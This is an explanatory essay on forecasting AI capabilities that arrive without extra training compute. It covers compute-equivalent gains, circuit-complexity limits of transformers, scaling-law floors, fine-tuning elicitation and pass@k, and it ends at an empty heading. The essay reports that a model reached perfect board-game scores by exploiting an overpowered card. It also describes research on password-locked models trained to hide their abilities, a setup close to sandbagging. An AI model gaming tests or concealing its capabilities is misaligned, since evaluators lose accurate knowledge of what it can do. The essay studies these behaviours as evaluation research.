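# Forecasting whether specified AI capabilities arrive without additional training compute

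## What is being forecast: a new capability at the same training budget

Developers improve AI systems by training them with more computation and by finding better methods. They usually do both at once, so when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, it is hard to tell whether the extra computation or the new method caused the improvement. Some forecasts avoid this problem by holding training computation fixed. The forecaster names an ability that earlier systems lacked however developers trained them, and estimates the probability that some system will show it by a certain date without a bigger training budget.

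### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training means adjusting the weights. In pre-training, usually the most expensive stage, software runs through a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights to make each prediction slightly better. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. For most products, training then stops. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news outlet Transformer, training happens in big chunks before release, and telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

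Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total number of additions and multiplications that a computer performs on numbers with decimal points. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes two per weight for every token processed. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating a thousand-token answer takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, around a billionth as much.

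Training compute is the arithmetic used to set a model's weights, before or after release. Inference compute is the arithmetic the finished model uses to answer, including any reasoning before the answer. A model can do much better by reasoning for an hour instead of a second, without any increase in training compute.

### Cheaper results and new results

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights anyone can download. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, as Anson Ho points out in an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Something other than compute had improved. But later GPT models trained with more compute also beat GPT-3 on MMLU, so a larger training run could also have achieved the higher score, and better methods reduced the compute needed to reach it.

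Ho draws this as a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The old method gives a rising curve, and a better method shifts the curve to the left. The horizontal gap between the curves is the compute saved at the same capability, and the vertical gap is the capability gained at the same compute. As long as the old curve keeps rising, both gaps describe the same improvement, because a large enough run with the old method reaches the same capability. If the old curve flattens out below the new level, the gain can no longer be described as a compute saving, because no amount of compute would get the old method to that level.

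Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, can save a lot of compute without producing a new capability. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the larger model it learned from, on 3% of the compute, but it could do nothing that BERT couldn't already do.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the saving a unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Their recipe has four steps:

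1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and record its score.
2. Spend the same C with the new method and record the higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to match that higher score.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Every run has to use its compute as efficiently as the method allows, since a badly trained old model would flatter the new method.

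Suppose the old method gets 60% on a mathematics benchmark with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new method gets 70% with the same budget. The old method needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 70%, which is eight times as much, so the gain is 8. Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute actually spent, which here is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On this benchmark, the new run performs as well as a run of the old method with eight times the compute.

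The same method might gain nothing on another benchmark. Learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its translation. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test isn't necessarily worth five times the compute overall, and that the figure depends on the family of models being compared. It can also change with the size of the run.

Often nobody has trained the larger old-style model that step three requires, so researchers can only give a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20. The true figure could be 25 or a million, and it's also possible that no amount of extra training compute would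 let an old-style model match Toolformer on these tests.

The most important case here is the last one, in which no amount of compute would bring the old method to the new score. C′ then does not exist, and the gain has no finite value. This is the strong sense of the claim that an earlier system could not do something "however trained". In the weaker sense, C′ exists but is more compute than anyone could buy. An old method that needed 10³² FLOP, for example, would need about 300 million GPT-3 training runs, which is finite but out of reach in practice. A forecaster has to say which sense is meant, because extrapolating a curve can support the weak claim, while the strong claim needs a reason why the curve stops short of the new score.

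### Why the answer matters

A legal cap on the size of training runs uses compute as a stand-in for capability. More efficient training methods weaken such a cap, but with some warning, because an ability appears first in a large run and then in smaller ones as methods improve, by most estimates several-fold a year. An ability that no older, larger system had could appear below the cap without that warning. Whether this can happen also matters to the debate over a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and the better systems that result speed it up further, all on existing chips. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, thinks a shortage of training compute could stall this loop, because much of the measured progress seems to come from a few methods that help only in ever larger runs. Methods that add a lot of capability at fixed compute would avoid the shortage. Ho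 suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them, but doesn't rule them out. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) reported early evidence that AI cannot yet automate this research.

### The question in four parts

A forecast of this kind needs a capability, a baseline system, a compute ceiling and a deadline. The question is whether, by the deadline, some system trained within the compute ceiling will show the capability, when the baseline system could not have shown it no matter how it was trained.

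A forecast has to define the capability as a carefully worded test with a passing mark. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long and fairly obscure card-driven board game, to see whether they learn from experience. In October 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. A forecast that used a perfect score as the sign of learning would have been counted as correct because of this loophole.

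The baseline is the earlier model or method that the new system must surpass. It needs a name and a date, because "current AI" will refer to different systems within months. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, although the testers had encouraged them to take notes. Later that year, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten playthroughs.

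The compute ceiling is the most training compute a system may use and still count. It can be stated as a number of FLOP or as "no more than the baseline used". The forecast also needs a deadline because without one it can never turn out false.

### A running example: a skill that outlives its notes

If a model picks up a skill while people are using it, keeping notes as it goes, and someone then deletes the notes, does the model still have the skill?

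Most products of late 2026 store what they learn in notes and leave the model's weights unchanged. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, for example, it is looking the name up, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) that stored feedback from their work in an external memory and then solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed, with no change to their weights. Without that memory, the agents would lose those gains. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already in wide use and changes to weights after release as still under research.

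That research has got further than the simple version of the example allows for. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, collected records of a model playing ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and boiled them down to a short summary of what worked. With the summary in view, the model played better. They then trained it to behave without the summary as it had behaved with it, and measured how much of the benefit survived:

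consolidation rate = (score after training, no summary − original score) / (score with summary − original score)

A rate of 100% means the model kept the whole benefit after the summary was removed. On games it had not seen before, a Qwen2.5 model reached 128 to 133%, so it played better without the summary than it originally had with it. On τ²-Bench, a simulated customer-service test, a different model kept only 38.5% of the benefit with one variant of the method and fell below its starting point with the other. But the summary had raised that model's success rate by only 4.4 points, from 60.3% to 64.7%, so a small change in the success rate would change the ratio a lot.

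*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when a system's stored notes can safely be withdrawn. The system trains a small model on these notes, tests each skill without them, and removes notes only for the skills that pass. Three of five question-answering skills passed. Removing their notes lowered answer quality by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, while removing nearly all the notes straight after training lowered it by 4.3. It is unclear how much of this was learning in use, because 584 of the 600 notes came from the benchmark's own training answers.

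Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, offers a partial commercial precedent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can ship new weights as often as every five hours. Composer therefore learns from use, and that learning ends up in its weights. But Cursor pools the learning across all its users and checks each version before release, and the published results are small shifts in averages, such as 2.28% more of the model's edits surviving in users' code. Nobody has shown that Composer learned a particular skill from one user and kept it.

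So "keeps a skill after its notes are deleted" is too easy to be worth forecasting, at least for small models with researchers preparing the lessons. What remains open is whether a system can do it from its own experience, many times in a row, without each new skill damaging the last. Zhang and colleagues did run a long sequence, and after 50 updates a model with 14 billion weights kept 88.9% of the benefit, but the updates were single facts. Even for facts, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) calls it undecided whether such changes can go on accumulating. The example therefore needs a harder form:

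- Capability: a released model practises ten card games, one after another, that nobody had published before its release. It gets no demonstrations from people or from stronger models. Testers then delete its notes, transcripts and every other stored record. In fresh play it keeps at least 90% of its improvement, averaged over the ten games, and its scores on a set of general benchmarks fall by no more than 2%. Each game must be one where practice had raised its score by at least 20 points out of 100.
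- Baseline system: a model of December 2026 whose weights stay fixed after release and which learns by keeping notes.
- Compute ceiling: 10²⁶ FLOP, an invented figure for what the baseline used, counting every change to the weights after release.
- Deadline: 31 December 2027.

The 20-point condition was added because of the τ²-Bench result. It also excludes a model that plays every new game well at the first attempt and so has nothing to retain. The compute ceiling leaves plenty of room for learning after release, because training a model of 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of its own play takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the total.

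The choice of baseline is open to dispute. With fixed weights, deleting the notes returns the model to exactly its state on release day. That would be true even if its developer had spent a thousand times more on training, and nobody could have trained it on the games in advance because they did not yet exist. By design, therefore, no C′ exists. A sceptic could fairly answer that this baseline is too easy to beat when Cortex has already been published. The same argument does not apply to Cortex, so somebody would have to run it on ten games in a row, with more and more compute, to find out where it stops.

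## Limits that can be proved from a system's design

The strong claim that an earlier system could not do something "however trained" needs a reason why more compute would not have helped. The strictest reason is that no setting of the system's weights produces the capability. Training only chooses weights, so no training run, however large, could then produce it. Such a limit follows from the system's design, and researchers can prove it without training anything.

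### Expressing a function and learning it

An architecture is the fixed procedure that combines weights with an input to produce an output. It expresses a function if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every possible input. Learning the function is harder, because a training run has to find such a setting from a limited number of examples. For example, some setting of a chatbot's weights would make it output next week's lottery numbers, but no training run could find that setting except by luck.

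If a proof shows that an architecture cannot express a function, no amount of training will make it compute that function, but even if a proof shows that it can, attempts to train it to do so may still fail.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point, and a small network then processes the result. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so only the layers themselves have to run in sequence. GPT-3 runs through its 96 layers once for each token it produces, whether the prompt is ten tokens long or two thousand.

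Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate reads some bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from input to output, which is the number of rounds it needs if all the gates that are ready work at once. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Three classes of problems matter here, and in all of them the size may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³:

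- AC0: the depth stays the same however long the input is. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and a gate may read any number of bits.
- TC0: the same, with extra gates that take a vote, giving 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1.
- NC1: each gate reads at most two bits, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of rounds.

NC1 contains all of TC0, because two-input gates can compute a majority vote in a logarithmic number of rounds. Most researchers believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0.

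Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision, answering at once, computes only functions in TC0. "Limited" here means that with n input tokens, each number inside the model has at most some multiple of log n bits, which is about enough to record a position in the text. In outline, the argument runs like this:

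1. A few numbers of that length have only polynomially many possible values between them. A circuit can therefore store any function of them as a lookup table and read it off in a fixed number of rounds.
2. Attention also has to add up as many as n numbers. Circuits with voting gates can do that in a fixed number of rounds too.
3. One layer therefore takes a fixed number of rounds, whatever the length of the input.
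4. The number of layers doesn't depend on the input either, so the whole model fits in a circuit of fixed depth.

This argument does not depend on the values of the weights, so the limit holds however much compute is used in training. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train at scale, and suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar limit.

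### Five cards and a long list of shuffles

One problem starts with five cards in a row. The input is a list of n shuffles, each a fixed rearrangement such as "swap the first and fourth cards" or "move the last card to the front", and the answer is the order of the cards after all n shuffles. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so there are 120 different shuffles.

Applying n shuffles one at a time takes n steps. A circuit needs fewer steps because any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, which it can look up in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. It combines all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs up the results, and repeats until one shuffle remains. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The circuit's depth grows with the logarithm of n, so the problem is in NC1. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026)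 uses the same pairing argument for a picture puzzle where a model must colour five lines that keep changing places.

Could a cleverer circuit do it in a fixed number of rounds? In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. A very shallow circuit can translate any NC1 problem into a list of shuffles, and the answer depends on whether those shuffles return the objects to their original order.

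Suppose a fixed-depth transformer could compose lists of shuffles of every length correctly without writing intermediate steps. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, a family of TC0 circuits could then solve the shuffle problem. Barrington's translation converts every problem in NC1 into a shuffle problem, so TC0 circuits could solve all of NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 differ, any fixed-depth transformer that answers this way gets some list wrong at some length, whatever its weights.

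The number five matters because shuffles of four objects break down into simple counters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can track those at any length.

A more restrictive version of the limit can be proved without a conjecture. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, however long the input is. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that with a constant number of bits, a fixed-depth transformer that answers without intermediate steps computes only functions in AC0. Computing the result of a series of shuffles of five objects is outside AC0. If each bit in a row represents a shuffle, with 1 meaning "swap the first two objects" and 0 meaning "do nothing", the objects end in their original order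 exactly when the number of 1s is even. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether that number is odd or even.

### Whether the classes really differ

For logarithmic precision, the limit still rests on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. Another assumption in complexity theory failed in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard. The theorist Lance Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and Fortnow finds no technique in it for separating the traditional classes (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

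TC0 and NC1 are traditional classes in this sense, and whether they differ is still unknown. *Applicative theories can count*, a logic paper from November 2026, lists the question among the open problems. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle it, because both classes are contained in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length.

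A forecaster who relies on the shuffle limit should therefore leave some probability for the assumption being false. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's confidence in a related conjecture, P ≠ NP, gives an idea of how much. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he says it fell from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis failed and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

### Writing the steps down

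The 2022 theorem applies to a model that answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal noted at the time that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own previous output. A model does this in a chain of thought, when it writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each token produced from the last layer becomes an input to the first, so the number of rounds of computation grows with the amount written.

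A chain of thought makes the shuffle problem easy to express. The model writes down the order of the cards after each shuffle. It finds each new order from the previous order and the next shuffle with a single lookup in the 120 × 120 table, so a list of n shuffles takes about n written steps.

How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of n tokens:

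- With about log n steps, the gain is slight at most. They found no concrete problem where so few steps would help.
- With about n steps, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, meaning any process that reads its input once and keeps track of a fixed number of possible states. The card problem is one of these, with 120 states.
- With a number of steps bounded by a power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

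The positive results use a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head divides its attention equally among the best-matching tokens. Li and colleagues reached a similar result with constant precision and realistic rounding. They showed that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow slowly as the input gets longer.

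They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) is in TC0, and shallow models learned it without writing steps. Theorists believe the other three tasks, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, are inherently serial. The models needed very many layers to solve these without written steps, or failed altogether, but when they wrote steps they succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

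This is a clear case of a new method adding a capability at the same training compute, assuming that the classes differ or that precision is constant. The capability is composing lists of five-object shuffles of any length. No amount of training compute C′ would give it to the baseline, a fixed-depth transformer that answers without writing out the steps. Training examples that include the steps are longer and take more compute to train on, but that can't affect the comparison, because the baseline would fail with any amount. The method mainly adds compute at inference, and the addition is small compared with training. If each intermediate order takes one token, a list of 1,000 shuffles adds about 1,000 tokens to the answer.

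A program outside the model can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) analyses a search program that looks for a route between two points in a network by querying a weak model about whether one point connects directly to another. The program always determines whether a route exists, using at most N² queries for N points. A model that writes only a limited number of steps cannot do this for every network unless TC0 equals NL, a complexity class that contains it.

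### Recurrent, padded and looped designs

Some architectures read text one token at a time and carry a running state forward, but several of the best known are still poorly suited to tracking shuffles. In a 2024 paper on "the illusion of state", Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that the state-space models S4 and Mamba have the same TC0 limit as transformers, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) recounts. These models update their state so simply that the effect of the whole text reduces to sums and products, which fixed-depth circuits with voting gates can calculate. The simple updates also let developers train the models in parallel.

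A small change to a recurrent design can remove the limit. Gated DeltaNet, a newer architecture, stores its state as a table of numbers S. Leaving out a factor that lets old information fade, each token changes the state like this:

new S = (I − β k kᵀ) × old S + β k vᵀ

Here I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and the model computes the vectors k and v and the number β from the token. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1. If β can go up to 2, one update can swap two rows of the table. For example, with β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2,

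I − 2 k kᵀ = the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0),

which exchanges the first row and the second. Any shuffle of five cards is a series of at most four such swaps. As *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* explains, the version with the wider range can express every task that involves tracking a finite number of states, including the card problem. The change adds no weights and no training compute.

The same paper tested how much of this ability models learn through training. It introduced StateBench, a set of problems in which a model tracks the values of variables through a long series of updates, with swaps as the hardest kind. The paper trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. On the problems with swaps, transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range learned those lengths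 perfectly and stayed accurate on sequences up to about ten times as long, although there are weights that would make it work at every length. With the narrower range, it became less accurate as soon as sequences were longer than those in training.

Ordinary training on text did not teach a model with 7 billion weights to solve the swap problems, although its architecture could express the solution. The model, which combined attention with the wider-range Gated DeltaNet, scored no better than chance at every length.

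An impossibility proof can also depend on an assumption that does not hold on real computers. An earlier theorem, which assumed exact arithmetic, showed that recurrent models like the narrower-range version cannot tell odd from even. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives a construction that can, by exploiting the rounding that happens on any real computer.

Padding a transformer's input with blank "pause" tokens lets it do more computation in parallel. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that, with enough pause tokens and logarithmic precision, fixed-depth transformers can express everything in TC0. The blank tokens act as extra gates, but they don't carry results from the last layer back to the first, so the number of sequential rounds stays the same. Some padded transformer of this kind can solve the card problem at every length without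 writing out intermediate steps if and only if TC0 equals NC1, which is unresolved.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. If the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can solve the card problem with a fixed set of weights, because each loop can do one round of combining shuffles in pairs. The loops still count toward a compute ceiling, since running a block 20 times during training takes about as much arithmetic as running 20 separate blocks, even though the looped model has far fewer weights.

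### How much this helps a forecaster

The theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, but every real test has a longest input. For any given length, a deep enough transformer with the right weights can solve the card problem without writing out steps. Even if each round of pairing took four layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for 24 rounds, which cover about 17 million shuffles. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a model of that depth to fail a test with 1,000 shuffles. If such models do fail, the more likely explanation is that training didn't find the right weights, and a larger run might find them.

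A proof that a model can't handle inputs of every length is weaker evidence about a test that can settle a forecast, because such a test has a maximum length. A developer with a bigger budget can add layers, which raises the length a model can handle. To rule that out, the forecaster has to fix the baseline's depth as well as its architecture, and then show that the test is too long for that depth, since the theorem doesn't give the length at which a model of that depth fails.

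The proofs are also hard to apply to forecasts because they concern perfect answers on every input, whereas a forecast usually sets a threshold of something like 90% on a sample. A model can sometimes reach that threshold with shortcuts that work at the input lengths it was trained on. Theorists have proved that even approximate answers are hard for some problems, but a forecaster has to check whether this is true of the problem in question.

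Few of the capabilities people bet on have such a proof. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), again assuming that certain complexity classes differ, list tasks that a transformer cannot do if it answers at once. The tasks include solving systems of linear equations, formally defined planning, and satisfiability (deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true). These tasks have exact mathematical definitions, which "writes a good novel" and "does the work of a junior accountant" lack. Even a fairly precise practical task can be hard to classify. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) considers how to infer what a student has mastered when each concept depends on others, and leaves open whether the general problem lies outside TC0.

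Real tasks sometimes contain the hard kind of state tracking. StateBench examined short Python programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the result. Many programs had very high counts, which is typical of the harder StateBench problems. This suggests the harder kinds of tracking matter for reading code, though it doesn't prove that a transformer must fail on any particular program.

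The theorems on immediate answers matter much less for current systems, because reasoning models routinely write long chains of thought. With enough steps, a transformer can express everything in P, which covers most of what people use computers for. If P ≠ NP, such a transformer still cannot solve satisfiability perfectly. But neural networks could still do fine on the problems people care about, as Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

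Current models still fail at long state tracking. On StateBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the easier kinds of update but fell to chance on the harder ones when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The TC0 limit can't fully explain this, because a transformer that wrote out every update correctly could solve these problems. A better training method might remove the failure at the same compute, and so might a larger run with the old method, but only experiments can distinguish these possibilities.

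## Testing what an earlier model could have been trained to do

Most capabilities have no impossibility proof like the one for shuffles, so a forecaster who says an earlier system could not have done something has to test the claim. The forecaster can train the old method at several sizes and see where its improvement levels off, fine-tune the old model on the task, or let the old model try thousands of times and look for a single success. These tests can refute the claim with one real success but can't prove it, because a bigger run, better training data or another thousand tries might have worked.

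### Where the old method's curve levels off

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The model gives a probability to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. For many methods the loss falls with training compute C roughly as

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the floor that the curve approaches but never reaches. A describes how far above the floor small runs start, and a describes how quickly larger runs close the gap.

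To run the test, researchers train several models of different sizes by the old method, fit the curve loss = E + A/C^a to their losses, where C is training compute, and measure the new method's loss on the same text. If the new loss is above E, the old method could match it with training compute C′ = (A / (new loss − E))^(1/a). If the new loss is below E by more than the uncertainty in E, the old method fails the test because its curve never falls below E.

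Suppose that the old method's runs of 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP reach losses of 2.60, 2.20 and 2.00. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance to 1.80, so the floor E is 1.80 and a is about 0.15. If a new method reaches 1.85 with 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method would need two more halvings to match it, or 10²⁸ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10,000. If the new method reaches 1.75, which is below the floor, the old method could not match it with any amount of compute, so the gain has no finite value.

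If the largest old run had scored 1.98 instead of 2.00, the fitted floor would drop to 1.71, and the old method could reach 1.75 with about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A 1% change in one measurement thus changes the estimate from no amount of compute being enough to three million times as much being enough. Extra runs make the fit steadier, but estimating the floor always requires extrapolating beyond the largest run anyone has done.

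Published floors are extrapolations too. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports curves that fit the data almost perfectly, but the true floor was unknown, so the fitted value had to be used instead. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the floor for one set of texts at 0.593 bits per byte, while the best model in the comparison had achieved a loss of 0.638. Sometimes a floor improves the fit even where theory predicts none. A large enough sparse autoencoder, a network that re-encodes another model's internal activity, can reproduce its input perfectly, yet in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) the curves fitted substantially worse without a floor, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

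Even short extrapolations can have errors large enough to change a conclusion. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) fitted curves to the losses of translation models trained on up to 256 million sentence pairs and predicted the loss at 512 million. For one architecture, the typical error ranged from 0.012 to 0.19, depending on the fitting method. In the example above, an error of 0.02 was enough to reverse the conclusion.

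There is also reason to doubt floors that differ between methods, because part of E is the unpredictability of the text, which no method can remove. A new method can get below the old floor only if that floor also includes some error that the old method never eliminates, and the fitted curve doesn't separate that error from the text's unpredictability. For this reason, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses a common floor when comparing two designs for models that handle images and text. Separate floors can account for differences within the measured range without identifying real limits.

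A curve can also flatten and then fall again. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) trained transformers on an artificial language with nested structure, and the loss fell in stages as the models moved from one approximation of the language to the next. A curve fitted during one stage would show a floor just before the next drop. Benchmark scores can also stall and then improve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model that seemed to have stalled at 30.0% accuracy reached 40.8% after 2,000 more training steps at a constant learning rate.

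### Fine-tuning the old model on the task

Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. In the strongest test of an older model, researchers fine-tune it on examples of the task and then score it on examples it has not seen. The model fails if it stays below the pass mark after serious attempts with different data and training methods. Even then, fine-tuning may have missed an ability the model had.

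In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models on purpose and then tried to recover them. For programming, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model, with 1 billion weights, when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the model without using the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability they had recovered.

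On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. Poor demonstrations worked less well. After training on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their own hidden level.

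Greenblatt and colleagues also tried elicitation without demonstrations. In each round the model wrote 640 answers, a program scored them, and the model trained on the best 64. After 50 rounds it had recovered most of its programming ability. The method did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave few correct answers to learn from. A tester who relied on this method alone would have wrongly concluded that the locked model lacked mathematical ability.

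These locked abilities were probably easier to recover than natural ones. While learning to hide an ability, the models also trained on many strong answers paired with the password, which may have kept the ability easy to elicit. In a small experiment, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock was part of a model's original training as when fine-tuning had added it afterwards.

Later work shows that training on demonstrations can make a model worse. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 200 expert examples of answering questions with a search tool. They tested the original and fine-tuned models on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 tries at each question, the original model solved 77 at least once and the fine-tuned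 model solved 73.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by teaching an ability instead of uncovering one. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied small models that had learned to rotate a five-digit string but had no training on a second operation, which adds three to the first digit. Qu then showed them examples that combined both operations and applied reinforcement learning. The models still solved none of the test problems with 100 examples, but solved between 17% and 40% at the first attempt with 300. The fine-tuning must have taught them the second operation, because they could not do it before.

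The difference between teaching a capability and revealing it is crucial for an auditor who wants to know what hidden capabilities a released model has, but it matters much less for these forecasts. If the claim is that the old system could not have shown a capability "however trained", then training that produces the capability refutes it, whether the training taught the capability or revealed it, provided the total compute stays within the amount being considered. The test set has to be new, because otherwise the model may have memorised the answers.

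### Letting the old model try many times

Repeated sampling needs no training. The tester has the old model answer the same problem n times with some randomness, counts the c correct answers, and estimates pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k estimates the share of problems the model can solve within k tries. The old model fails on a problem if it produces no correct answer even at the largest k.

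Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion weights. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds.

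The pattern is clear in their results for a model with 7 billion weights on 821 competition problems kept out of training:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning, since a wrong argument can produce the right answer. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems that the base model solved. The measure isn't biased towards base models, since a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, beat its base model at every number of attempts k.

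*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports this for short training runs. It examined 29 problems that a small model failed when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

### Getting the same gain without training

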